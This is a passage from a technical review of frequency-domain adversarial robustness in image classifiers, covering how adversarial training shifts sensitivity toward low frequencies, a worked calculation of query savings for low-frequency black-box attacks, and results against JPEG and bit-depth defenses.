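Maiya and colleagues also attacked each network at one frequency at a time. Like Sharma and colleagues, they apply a DCT mask inside the attack, but their mask M keeps a single frequency. With D for the DCT and α for the step size, each PGD step is

$$\delta_f = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(D^{-1}\left(D(\nabla_x L)\odot M\right)\right)$$

The network's accuracy under this attack measures its vulnerability at that frequency. Unlike a heat map, the attack adapts to each image, and it gives absolute accuracies that one can compare before and after adversarial training. Its main weakness is the sign function, which makes a smooth wave closer to a square one and so adds frequencies the mask was supposed to exclude. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the function for compatibility with Auto-Attack, a standard set of attacks.

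Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured margins instead. The margin of an image x in a subspace S is the length of the smallest perturbation in S that changes the prediction F:

$$\text{margin}_S(x) = \min_{\delta \in S} \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$$

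Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the DeepFool attack to estimate the margin, the distance to the nearest decision boundary, in equally sized blocks along the diagonal of the DCT grid, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. A small margin means that the network is easy to fool in that block. Because there is no fixed budget, margins can still distinguish between blocks where a fixed-budget attack would succeed on every image. However, they do not directly measure robustness under an ℓ∞ budget, and the perturbed pixels were allowed to leave the valid range because the goal was to measure distances, not to produce usable attacks.

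### Relative and absolute shifts

"Adversarial training makes a model more sensitive to low frequencies" can describe a relative or an absolute shift. In a relative shift, low frequencies account for a larger share of the model's remaining sensitivity. In an absolute shift, low-frequency perturbations fool the model more easily than before adversarial training.

A linear classifier makes the difference easy to calculate. Its margin in a subspace S, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write it in one of their proofs, is

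$$\lVert\delta_S(x)\rVert_2 = \frac{|w^T x|}{\lVert \mathcal{P}_S(w)\rVert_2}$$

where w is the gradient, |wᵀx| is the gap in score that the attacker has to close and 𝒫_S(w) is the part of the gradient inside S. In the invented example below, the gap is always 2, and the spectrum has just a low half and a high half.

| | Before adversarial training | After, relative shift only | After, relative and absolute shift |
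|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, low half | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient length, high half | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low half's share of gradient power | 20% | 94% | 99% |
| Smallest fooling perturbation, low half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Smallest fooling perturbation, high half | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The low half's share rises above 90% in both of the last two columns, so their normalized gradient profiles would look nearly the same. But an attacker who keeps to low frequencies needs a perturbation twice as large as before in the relative case, and one a third smaller than before in the absolute case.

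A relative shift still matters to attackers. In the third column, low frequencies are the better choice by a factor of four, even though the network has become more robust to them. This ratio between subspaces also determines how many queries an attacker can save by restricting the attack to low frequencies. The absolute numbers matter more to defenders, who need them to tell whether adversarial training has created a new weakness.

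Fourier sensitivity and perturbation gradients can show only relative shifts in sensitivity. Real networks are also nonlinear, and training changes both the gap and the gradient. Margins, heat maps and accuracies under restricted attacks can show absolute shifts.

### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the methods show that adversarial training shifts sensitivity toward low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found that a ResNet-18's perturbation gradients tended toward high frequencies and that high-frequency attacks did the most damage. Both trends reversed after PGD training at ε = 8/255. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same shift with a ResNet-50. The ordinary network was most sensitive to high frequencies, while the one trained with ℓ2 PGD at ε = 1 was most sensitive to low frequencies.

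There is less agreement about which frequencies classifiers are sensitive to before adversarial training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a DenseNet-121 with ordinary training had nearly uniform margins across the spectrum. The heat map from Bernhard and colleagues shows that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is sensitive to both low and high frequencies, so it was probably using information from the whole spectrum.

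Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, kept only the lowest 8×8 block of Fourier frequencies in each CIFAR-10 image. On these filtered images, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 17.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and from 82.0% to 57.8% for an adversarially trained one. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) reports similar experiments and concludes that adversarially trained models depend heavily on low frequencies and overlook high ones.

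*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports results consistent with the earlier work. It splits adversarial examples into frequency bands and tests which bands harm the classifier. The middle and high frequencies harm standard models, while the low and middle ones harm adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-10 networks. All of these findings concern which frequencies in an image or perturbation matter most to a given network. They support a relative shift toward lower frequencies after adversarial training, but they don't establish whether adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to low frequencies than standard networks in absolute terms.

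### ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues repeated their measurements on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version with 64×64 images. They used a budget of 4/255 and, for ImageNet, "free" adversarial training, a form of PGD training that needs less computation because it uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the network. The perturbation gradients of the ordinary networks were already in the low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Adversarial training also made the networks more robust to single-frequency attacks across the whole spectrum, but the overall trend across frequencies stayed the same, and the most vulnerable frequencies stayed roughly where they were.

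They also tested the importance of low frequencies by deleting parts of the spectrum at random from the training images. Removing 90% of the lowest 16 of the 64 frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 classifier can evidently learn from other frequencies when the low ones are missing, while an ImageNet classifier depends much more on the low ones.

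By contrast, Krishnamachari and colleagues report that their ordinary ImageNet networks responded to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. After ℓ2 PGD training at ε = 3, networks of several architectures were most sensitive to low frequencies, which suggests that adversarial training shifts the profile on ImageNet.

The two groups agree about the adversarially trained networks but disagree about the ordinary ones, so the method of adversarial training cannot explain the conflict, though three other differences can.

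The two groups draw the line between low and high frequencies in different places. Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the spectrum into thirds by distance from the center. Their low band holds waves longer than 6 pixels, the middle band waves of 3 to 6 pixels, and the high band anything shorter. Maiya and colleagues call the first 33 of their 64 frequencies low. By the half-wave rule, this includes patterns that repeat every 2.7 pixels and practically all of the 3-to-6-pixel band. The same peak can therefore fall in Krishnamachari and colleagues' middle band and in the low half of Maiya and colleagues' spectrum.

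The rings also distort the comparison because those farther from the center contain more frequencies. In a 224-pixel image, there are about 63 frequencies at distance 10 and about 630 at distance 100, so a network equally sensitive to every frequency would have a Fourier-sensitivity profile ten times higher at distance 100 than at distance 10. Where such a profile peaks, the average power per frequency is already falling. A network whose profile peaks at middle frequencies may therefore still respond most strongly to individual low frequencies.

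Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring margins in blocks of equal size. They also used a ResNet-50, the architecture in Krishnamachari and colleagues' main ImageNet comparison. With ordinary training, its margins were smallest at low frequencies and large at high ones, and other convolutional networks had similar profiles. This supports Maiya and colleagues and fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that low-frequency perturbations were more effective than middle- and high-frequency ones from equally large subspaces, even on an ordinary network.

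Architecture accounts for some of the remaining difference. Krishnamachari and colleagues found Inception v3 more sensitive to low frequencies than other ordinary networks. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, responded to middle and high frequencies. ResNet-18, the network Maiya and colleagues used for most of their measurements, responded across the spectrum, but less at the high end. A claim about "ImageNet classifiers" may therefore hold for one family of networks but not another.

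Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested networks on blurred images, and their results fit the view that the shift is smaller on large photographs. They trained on 25 ImageNet classes and removed all waves shorter than about 11 pixels from the test images. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 54.2% with ordinary training and from 81.8% to 54.3% with PGD training (ℓ2, ε = 3), so adversarial training made almost no difference to accuracy without high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, with waves shorter than about 6 pixels removed, accuracy was 18.6% with ordinary training and 67.5% with PGD training (ℓ2, ε = 1).

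TinyImageNet seems to lie in between. When Huang and colleagues kept half of the frequencies along each axis, an ordinary ResNet-18 retained 30% of its original accuracy and an adversarially trained one retained 69%. On that dataset, adversarial training increased the network's reliance on low frequencies, even if its vulnerability was already concentrated at those frequencies.

### Does low-frequency robustness get worse?

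For small adversarial perturbations, the evidence suggests that adversarial training does not reduce robustness at low frequencies in absolute terms. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared margins before and after ℓ2 PGD training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (DenseNet-121) and ImageNet (ResNet-50). Margins were significantly larger after training on all three datasets, and the largest increase was at high frequencies, so low-frequency robustness fell only relative to high-frequency robustness. Maiya and colleagues found that accuracy under single-frequency attacks improved across the spectrum on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. Huang and colleagues found adversarially trained networks less sensitive to single waves in most regions of their heat maps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

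Adversarially trained networks often handle fog and contrast loss badly. Both are large, smooth changes to an image that mostly affect its low frequencies. The table combines CIFAR-10 measurements from Yin and colleagues, averaged over five severity levels, with measurements from Krishnamachari and colleagues on 25 ImageNet classes at the second severity level. It includes defocus blur for comparison, since blurring mainly affects high frequencies.

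| Network | Training | Clean images | Defocus blur | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 96.3% | 84.6% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 83.6% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| 25 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 40.9% | 44.6% |
| 25 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | PGD, ℓ2, ε = 3 | 81.8% | 58.4% | 18.5% | 13.7% |

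On the ImageNet classes, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 3 points on clean images and 31 points in fog. The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Accuracy falls by 17 points in fog, almost twice the drop on clean images, but it falls less under reduced contrast than on clean images. The heat maps from Yin and colleagues also show a loss at the very lowest frequencies.

These results are consistent with the margins, because fog changes pixel values much more than an attacker with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255 could. Adversarial training can make a network harder to fool with a small, carefully chosen low-frequency perturbation but easier to confuse with a large, arbitrary one. The margins and restricted attacks are the more relevant evidence here because the attacks in this field have small budgets.

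All of these networks were trained with PGD or a close variant, which appears to improve robustness at low frequencies, though less than at high ones. Ensemble training seems to have left low-frequency robustness roughly unchanged, judging by the white-box results of Sharma and colleagues.

### Training against low-frequency perturbations

If adversarially trained networks remain weakest at low frequencies, an obvious remedy is to train them on low-frequency perturbations. Yin and colleagues tried a non-adversarial version of this on CIFAR-10. They measured the average frequency spectrum of the changes that the fog corruption makes to images, then trained a network with random noise that had the same spectrum. Training on this "fog noise" reduced accuracy on the fog corruption itself, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest setting and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest.

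In this experiment, Yin and colleagues found that training on low-frequency random noise made their network more robust to single low-frequency waves. The benefit did not transfer to fog, which has the same average spectrum as the noise but a different structure. Maiya and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that low-frequency training does not help against low-frequency perturbations, then report the opposite result from their own experiments. The two papers conflict much less than Maiya and colleagues suggest.

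Yin and colleagues suspect that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore than high ones, because natural images have most of their content there.

Maiya and colleagues restricted adversarial training perturbations to part of the spectrum. They trained one network for each of four equal frequency bands, then 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations at a single frequency. They attacked every network at every frequency. On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, each network was robust at the frequency it was trained on, even when that frequency was low. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks at a fairly wide range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies generalized less.

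Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency robustness is intrinsically hard or whether the training examples merely lacked low-frequency perturbations. A network can learn it if the training attack supplies the right perturbations, but the robustness does not extend far to other frequencies.

In a further experiment, Maiya and colleagues gave the four bands unequal budgets. Band i received

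$$\eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-i}, \qquad K = 4$$

so the shares were ε/4, ε/3, ε/2 and ε. One network received the largest share at the low end of the spectrum and another at the high end. The network trained mainly against low-frequency perturbations came closest to the robustness of standard adversarial training. The one trained mainly against high-frequency perturbations was less robust but classified clean images better, except on CIFAR-10.

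They then varied the balance continuously, with a weight λ on the low half of the spectrum and 1 − λ on the high half:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}})$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger λ generally increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy. On ImageNet, however, robustness dropped sharply at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to frequencies just above the halfway point, which matter on ImageNet but receive almost no training at that setting. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose slightly and then fell steeply, because high frequencies matter there too. The best mix of frequencies depends on the dataset, and on all three it includes more than low frequencies.

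The cost in clean accuracy on the two larger datasets supports the explanation that Yin and colleagues gave.

PGD training may already expose networks mostly to low-frequency perturbations, even when it isn't restricted to them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the perturbations produced during ℓ2 PGD training on CIFAR-10 and found that their energy was concentrated in the low frequencies throughout training, with hardly any in the high frequencies. This strengthens the case that PGD training is why the CIFAR-10 network tested by Sharma and colleagues was not especially vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. None of these studies measured this for the one-step examples used in ensemble training.

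Surprisingly, although the training perturbations in the same experiment were at low frequencies, the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with an artificial dataset in which either of two features is enough to classify every example. One feature is small but separates the classes with a straight line. The other is large but alternates between the classes, so using it takes a complicated boundary. When the small feature had a size below 0.2, the network used only the alternating one. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the small feature. Moving the training examples slightly along one direction had changed the network's behavior in a completely different direction. They argue that adversarial training similarly makes small low-frequency changes to the images, which lead the network to drop the high-frequency features it previously used.

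### Low-frequency reliance is not robustness

Relying on low frequencies does not by itself make a network robust. Huang and colleagues trained networks on images with the high frequencies removed. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 was vulnerable at the frequencies that remained. It reached 92.0% accuracy on clean images but 0.05% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.7% under the same attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

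Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found a similar pattern in a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features, without adversarial training, and measured its response to PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. Much like an adversarially trained network, it was less sensitive to high frequencies than an ordinary network. It also resisted very small perturbations better, but it needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness, so low sensitivity to high frequencies is weak evidence that a defense works.

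### How the dataset changes the result

Bernhard and colleagues added a penalty during ordinary training that pushes the network to give the same output for an image and for a filtered copy. With f for the logits, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1 \lVert f(x) - f(x^{\text{low}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert f(x) - f(x^{\text{high}})\rVert_2^2$$

where L_CE is the usual classification loss and x^low and x^high are copies with only low or only high frequencies. They evaluated the networks with white-box PGD at ε = 0.03, which is slightly less than 8/255.

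With the low-frequency penalty alone, accuracy under attack reached up to 41% on SVHN, a dataset of 32×32 photographs of house numbers. The same penalty gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 or on Small ImageNet, a set of ten broad classes that they assembled from ImageNet. Using both penalties raised the best result to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on Small ImageNet, but gave only 30% on SVHN. They explain this by saying that the useful information in SVHN is almost entirely at low frequencies, while the other two datasets have useful information across the spectrum.

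Combining the penalties with PGD training changed their effect again. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency penalty, which had not helped on its own, raised accuracy under attack from 55% to 60% with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already pushed the network toward low frequencies, so the high-frequency penalty could now help.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested more directly whether the data determine the profile. They reversed the order of the DCT coefficients in every image, swapping the lowest frequencies with the highest, and trained networks on the result. People cannot recognize objects in such images, but a ResNet-50 still reached 68% accuracy on the reversed ImageNet, compared with 76% on the original. Its small margins moved to the high frequencies, which now held the content of the photographs. The architecture and image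 size were the same, so the sensitivity must have followed the data. On CIFAR-10, where margins were already nearly uniform, reversing the spectrum changed little.

These experiments weaken Sharma and colleagues' explanation for why their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results differ, which is that a 32×32 image is too small for low and high frequencies to differ much. SVHN images are just as small, yet Krishnamachari and colleagues found ordinary SVHN networks clearly more sensitive to low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues retrained their networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and found profiles similar to those at full size. That leaves image content, training method and budget as possible reasons for the difference.

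## How many queries a low-frequency restriction should save: a calculation

A score-based attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries, so the saving from a low-frequency restriction depends on how much of the gradient lies at low frequencies. We can calculate the saving from published formulas for the quality of such an estimate. The calculation assumes an idealized attack, and real attacks save less.

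### How much of the gradient q queries recover

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the current image x, and let d now stand for the number of values in the image, which is 150,528 for a 224×224 color image. The attacker picks a direction u of length 1, moves the image a tiny distance σ along it and observes how the loss changes:

$$\frac{L(x+\sigma u)-L(x)}{\sigma}\approx u^\top g$$

One such probe costs one query and gives the component of g along u. After q probes in random, mutually perpendicular directions, the attacker adds up the components:

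$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{q}(u_i^\top g)\,u_i$$

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that no other use of the same answers gives a direction closer to g. The squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g equals the squared length of ĝ divided by that of g. A complete set of d perpendicular directions would recover all of g, so each random direction recovers 1/d of its squared length on average. The expected share from q probes is therefore q/d. With 100 queries on this image size, it is 0.07%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.026.

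Now suppose that the attacker probes only inside a subspace S with k dimensions, which holds a share a of the gradient's squared length:

$$a=\frac{\lVert \mathcal{P}_S(g)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}$$

The same argument applies inside S. If q is at most k, the probes recover q/k of the part of the gradient in S, which is a·q/k of the whole gradient.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derived almost the same expression for independent probes, which need not be perpendicular. In the notation used here, it is a·q/(k+q−1). With the 50 probes and 7,500 dimensions they used, the two expressions differ by less than 1%.

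### The gain and the break-even point

Dividing the restricted share by the unrestricted one gives the gain:

$$\frac{a\,q/k}{q/d}=\frac{a\,d}{k}$$

At r = 1/8 the subspace has k = 2,352 dimensions, and the full space has d/k = 64 times as many. If the subspace holds a fraction a of the gradient's squared length, each query recovers a·d/k times as much as in the full space, which is 6.4 times for a = 0.1 and 32 times for a = 0.5. The restriction saves queries when a exceeds k/d, which is 1.6% here.

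A subspace chosen at random holds a share of k/d on average, so it gains nothing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) make this point in *QEBA* about their own attack, which sees only labels. This counts against the search-space explanation, at least for attackers who estimate gradients, because exploring fewer dimensions saves no queries if the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion. A low-frequency restriction helps only if the classifier responds to low frequencies more than their number would suggest. A smoothing filter in front of the classifier also raises *a*, because it weakens the gradient at high frequencies.

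An attacker can measure the gain before committing to a subspace. The average squared response to a random probe is ‖g‖²/d in the full space and a‖g‖²/k in the subspace, and the gain is the second divided by the first. Cheng and colleagues use ten random probes to estimate the gradient's length in their 2019 attack, so a rough test would take a few dozen queries.

### The ceiling

A restricted search can recover at most the share a, which it reaches after k probes. The unrestricted search keeps improving and overtakes it at q = a·d.

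| Queries | Unrestricted | Low-frequency, a = 0.1 | Low-frequency, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 21% |
| 2,352 | 1.6% | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 10% | 50% |
| 15,053 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 75,264 | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The unrestricted share rises in a straight line with the number of queries, reaching 100% at 150,528. The restricted shares rise steeply until 2,352 queries and then stay flat. The unrestricted share overtakes the restricted one at about 15,000 queries when a = 0.1 and at about 75,000 when a = 0.5. Most query attacks stop well before 75,000 queries, though some use more than 15,000.

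The 2021 paper by Cheng and colleagues notes the same drawback, since an attack confined to a subspace may never reach the best solution. The ceiling only binds an attacker who stays inside, however. After using up the subspace, the attacker can probe the remaining d − k dimensions and recover

$$a+(1-a)\,\frac{q-k}{d-k}$$

which is more than q/d whenever a is above the break-even point and the search is incomplete. With a = 0.5 and 10,000 queries this gives 53%, compared with 6.6% for a search that ignored frequency.

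### From recovered share to query counts

The share needed to fool the classifier depends on the image. Let m be the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and let ε be the budget in the ℓ2 norm. If the network is close to linear within the budget, a step of length ε along ĝ succeeds when the cosine between ĝ and g is at least m/ε. The attacker therefore needs to recover a share of (m/ε)², which takes about

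$$q_{\text{full}}=d\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad q_{\text{low}}=\frac{k}{a}\left(\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

queries. The ratio is again a·d/k. The second formula holds only when (m/ε)² is at most a, since otherwise the subspace contains no perturbation that is small enough.

The white-box results of Guo, Frank and Weinberger allow a rough check. In a linear network, restricting the perturbation to a subspace multiplies the smallest mean squared error by 1/a. At r = 1/8, their Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 2.5 times the error of the unrestricted attack, which implies that a is about 0.4 and that the restriction should reduce queries by a factor of about 26. In their query attacks, the restriction reduced queries by a factor of only two to four.

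Part of the gap probably comes from the way attacks take steps. Many move a fixed distance along the estimated direction, however good the estimate is. Progress per step then grows with the cosine, which is the square root of the recovered share, so a gain of 26 cuts the number of steps only about fivefold. Cheng and colleagues used such steps in 2019, and their restriction to 7,500 dimensions reduced average query counts by factors of 1.4 to 2.0 on three ordinary ImageNet networks. Real networks are also curved, and a white-box attack can follow the curve over many steps to find perturbations that a single gradient would miss. The implied value of a may therefore be too high. The formula is more useful for working out whether a change to the network raises or lowers the saving than for predicting the size of the saving.

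### What adversarial training changes

The changes in perturbation gradients that Maiya and colleagues observed suggest that adversarial training raises a, though their maps give no value for it. Adversarial training also increases m, the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so an attacker has to recover a larger share of the gradient.

The following numbers are invented, with r = 1/8 and a 224×224 image.

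| Network and image | m/ε | a | Queries, unrestricted | Queries, low-frequency | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,500 | 120 | 13-fold |
| Adversarially trained, vulnerable image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24,000 | 750 | 32-fold |
| Adversarially trained, more robust image | 0.8 | 0.5 | 96,000 | Out of reach | None |
| Adversarially trained, very robust image | 1.2 | 0.5 | Out of reach | Out of reach | None |

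The low-frequency attack needs about six times as many queries on the vulnerable image as on the ordinary network, yet its saving relative to the unrestricted attack more than doubles. Adversarial training weakens the low-frequency attack in absolute terms, but it weakens the unrestricted attack more. A shift toward low frequencies does not by itself remove the low-frequency attack's advantage, because a larger a increases the gain at any fixed block size.

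The low-frequency query count depends only on the smallest fooling perturbation inside the subspace, whose length is m/√a in a linear network. Sharma and colleagues suspect that ensemble training left the ImageNet defenses as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as before. If so, ensemble training would raise only the unrestricted count. PGD training seems to increase robustness at all frequencies, but less at low ones, so both counts should rise, the unrestricted one faster.

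The advantage could still disappear for individual images. In the third row of the table, the attacker needs to recover 64% of the gradient's squared length, but the subspace holds only 50%, so the low-frequency search fails. If adversarial training makes most images that robust, restricting the search lowers the success rate even though it helps on the easier images. A typical limit of 10,000 queries instead favors the low-frequency search. Within that limit, an unrestricted search recovers 6.6% of the gradient's squared length and so succeeds only when m/ε is below about 0.26, while a low-frequency search with a = 0.5 succeeds up to about 0.71. The saving would then appear mainly as a higher success rate. The low-frequency attack could even have a higher average query count over successful attacks, because that average would include its successes on harder images.

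### Where the estimate breaks down

Most experiments on adversarially trained networks use an ℓ∞ budget, and the strongest small step under that norm depends on the signs of the gradient:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The left side is the increase in loss from using the signs of the estimate, and the right side is the increase from using the true signs. If the entries of g and ĝ behaved like jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the ratio of the two sides would on average equal the cosine between g and ĝ, and the gain formula would carry over. This no longer holds when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that recovering the signs of the top 20–30% of gradient entries is enough for success rates above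 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The share of squared length may then poorly predict the number of queries.

Some ℓ∞ attacks do not estimate a gradient. RayS, for example, starts with the same sign for every pixel value and flips the signs of progressively smaller blocks, keeping a flip if it brings the decision boundary closer. Flipping whole blocks already exploits the tendency of neighboring pixels to have similar gradients, so an explicit low-frequency restriction can save fewer queries here than in attacks that use pixel noise.

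Decision-based attacks fit the estimate only in part. An attacker near the decision boundary can learn the sign of a directional derivative from one label, but not its size. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated the expected squared cosine for perpendicular probes with answers of this kind:

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

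For more than a few probes, this is about 64% of q/d. The same loss applies inside a subspace, so it does not change the gain. But these attacks also use queries on binary searches for the boundary, and a frequency restriction does not reduce the number of queries each search needs. The formula fits the boundary attack even less well, since that attack does not estimate a gradient.

Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions can hold half the gradient's length, so a = 0.25 and the gain is 4. With their 100 probes, the expected cosine should double from about 0.02 to 0.04. Li and colleagues give about 0.06, which exceeds their theorem's upper limit of 0.052 for these values.

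The share a also varies from image to image, so a calculation from its average can miss images that need more queries under the restriction. If half the images had a = 0.5 and the other half a = 0.01, the average of about 0.26 would give a 16-fold saving at r = 1/8, but the second half would need about 1.6 times as many queries as without the restriction. Guo, Frank and Weinberger dealt with this variation by starting several runs at each of four frequency ratios, from 1/4 to 1/32, and repeatedly dropping the least successful half. The dropped runs also use queries.

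Finally, the calculation assumes that each gradient estimate starts from scratch. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found in *Prior Convictions* (2018) that successive gradients along an attack's path are strongly correlated, so an attacker can reuse the results of earlier queries. Reuse works like a larger q. It helps both searches, but the low-frequency search reaches its ceiling sooner, and after that only the unrestricted search benefits.

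## Query attacks on models defended by JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and denoisers

Guo and colleagues tested low-frequency query attacks in their 2018 study, first on an undefended ImageNet classifier and then on the same classifier with JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction applied to its inputs. The low-frequency attack succeeded against both defenses, while the same attack with ordinary pixel noise failed. Later experiments confirm that smooth noise helps against defended models, but cast doubt on whether frequency is the main reason the pixel attack failed.

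### The boundary attack and NES

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the boundary attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In each step, the attacker adds random noise η to the current misclassified image z, pulls the result back to the old distance from the original image x, and then moves it a small fraction c of the way toward x:

$$\tilde z = x + (1-c)\,\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert_2}{\lVert z+\eta-x\rVert_2}\,(z+\eta-x)$$

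The attacker replaces z with z̃ if the model still misclassifies z̃. The attacker therefore always has a working adversarial image, and further queries only make the perturbation smaller.

Guo and colleagues restricted this attack to low frequencies by drawing η from the low-frequency subspace. They expected more of the proposed steps to keep the label wrong, so the attacker would waste fewer queries.

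Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a score-based attack. The attacker submits m noisy copies of the current image, observes the loss L for each and adds up the noise patterns, weighted by the loss:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(z+\eta_i)\,\eta_i$$

The sum estimates the gradient because patterns that raise the loss get more weight than patterns that lower it. For a targeted attack, L measures how far the model is from predicting the chosen label, so the attacker steps against ĝ. Guo and colleagues again changed only the noise. If every η lies in the low-frequency subspace, the weighted sum does too.

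A single frequency ratio of 1/2 worked well enough for all images with NES, while the boundary attack needed a ratio between 1/4 and 1/32 chosen separately for each image. When the boundary attack used a larger fixed ratio, the perturbation shrank quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled. With smaller ratios, progress was slower but continued for longer. The calculation of expected savings fits the boundary attack poorly, since it predicts that progress should stall sooner in a smaller subspace.

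### Query counts without a defense

Before running either attack, Guo and colleagues tested random noise on an ordinary ResNet-50. At equal perturbation length, noise from the low-frequency subspace with r = 1/8 fooled the network most often, and noise from the full pixel space did so least often. This is direct evidence that the network is more sensitive to low frequencies.

They then ran the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The boundary attack was untargeted and counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001. The NES attack was targeted and could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, just under 8/255. The medians below include only successful runs.

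| Attack | Median queries, pixel noise | Median queries, low-frequency noise | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack (untargeted) | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6-fold |
| NES (targeted) | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8-fold |

The low-frequency NES attack also succeeded on slightly more images (98.6% compared with 94.7%), so failing on hard images does not explain its lower query count.

The comparison for the boundary attack is less clean because the two versions use different numbers of queries per step. The original attack checks the label twice in each step, once after adding noise and once after moving toward x, and uses the first answer to adjust the size of the noise. Guo and colleagues found that the low-frequency version worked better with a large, fixed noise size, which made the first check unnecessary and cut each step from two queries to one. If the pixel version could also drop that check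 without needing more steps, its median would be about 2,010 queries, and low frequencies would account for a 1.8-fold saving, the same as for NES. If it would need more steps, the saving from low frequencies is between 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Guessing Smart*. They also ran the boundary attack with smooth noise, but they used Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for generating natural-looking random textures. Perlin patterns are concentrated at low frequencies without a sharp cutoff, and the team expected them to resemble those from the DCT. They attacked an undefended Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label, and used the same starting images with and without Perlin noise.

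After 15,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 33% of images with ordinary noise and 57% with Perlin noise. With Perlin noise, it had already reached 31% after 5,000 queries, so it needed about a third as many queries for a similar success rate. Brunner and colleagues also concentrated the noise on the parts of the image where z and x differed most, which raised the success rate to 80% when combined with Perlin noise.

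### JPEG compression and 3-bit color

Guo and colleagues put either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction to 3 bits per color value in front of the same ResNet-50. They ran both versions of the boundary attack for 30,000 queries on 1,000 images that the defended network classified correctly. The attacker queried the whole defended system but did not know which defense it used.

With pixel noise, the average perturbation hardly shrank against either defense, whereas with low-frequency noise the average mean squared error fell to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had promoted label-only attacks partly because they were more robust to simple defenses than gradient- or score-based attacks, but this did not hold for the pixel version.

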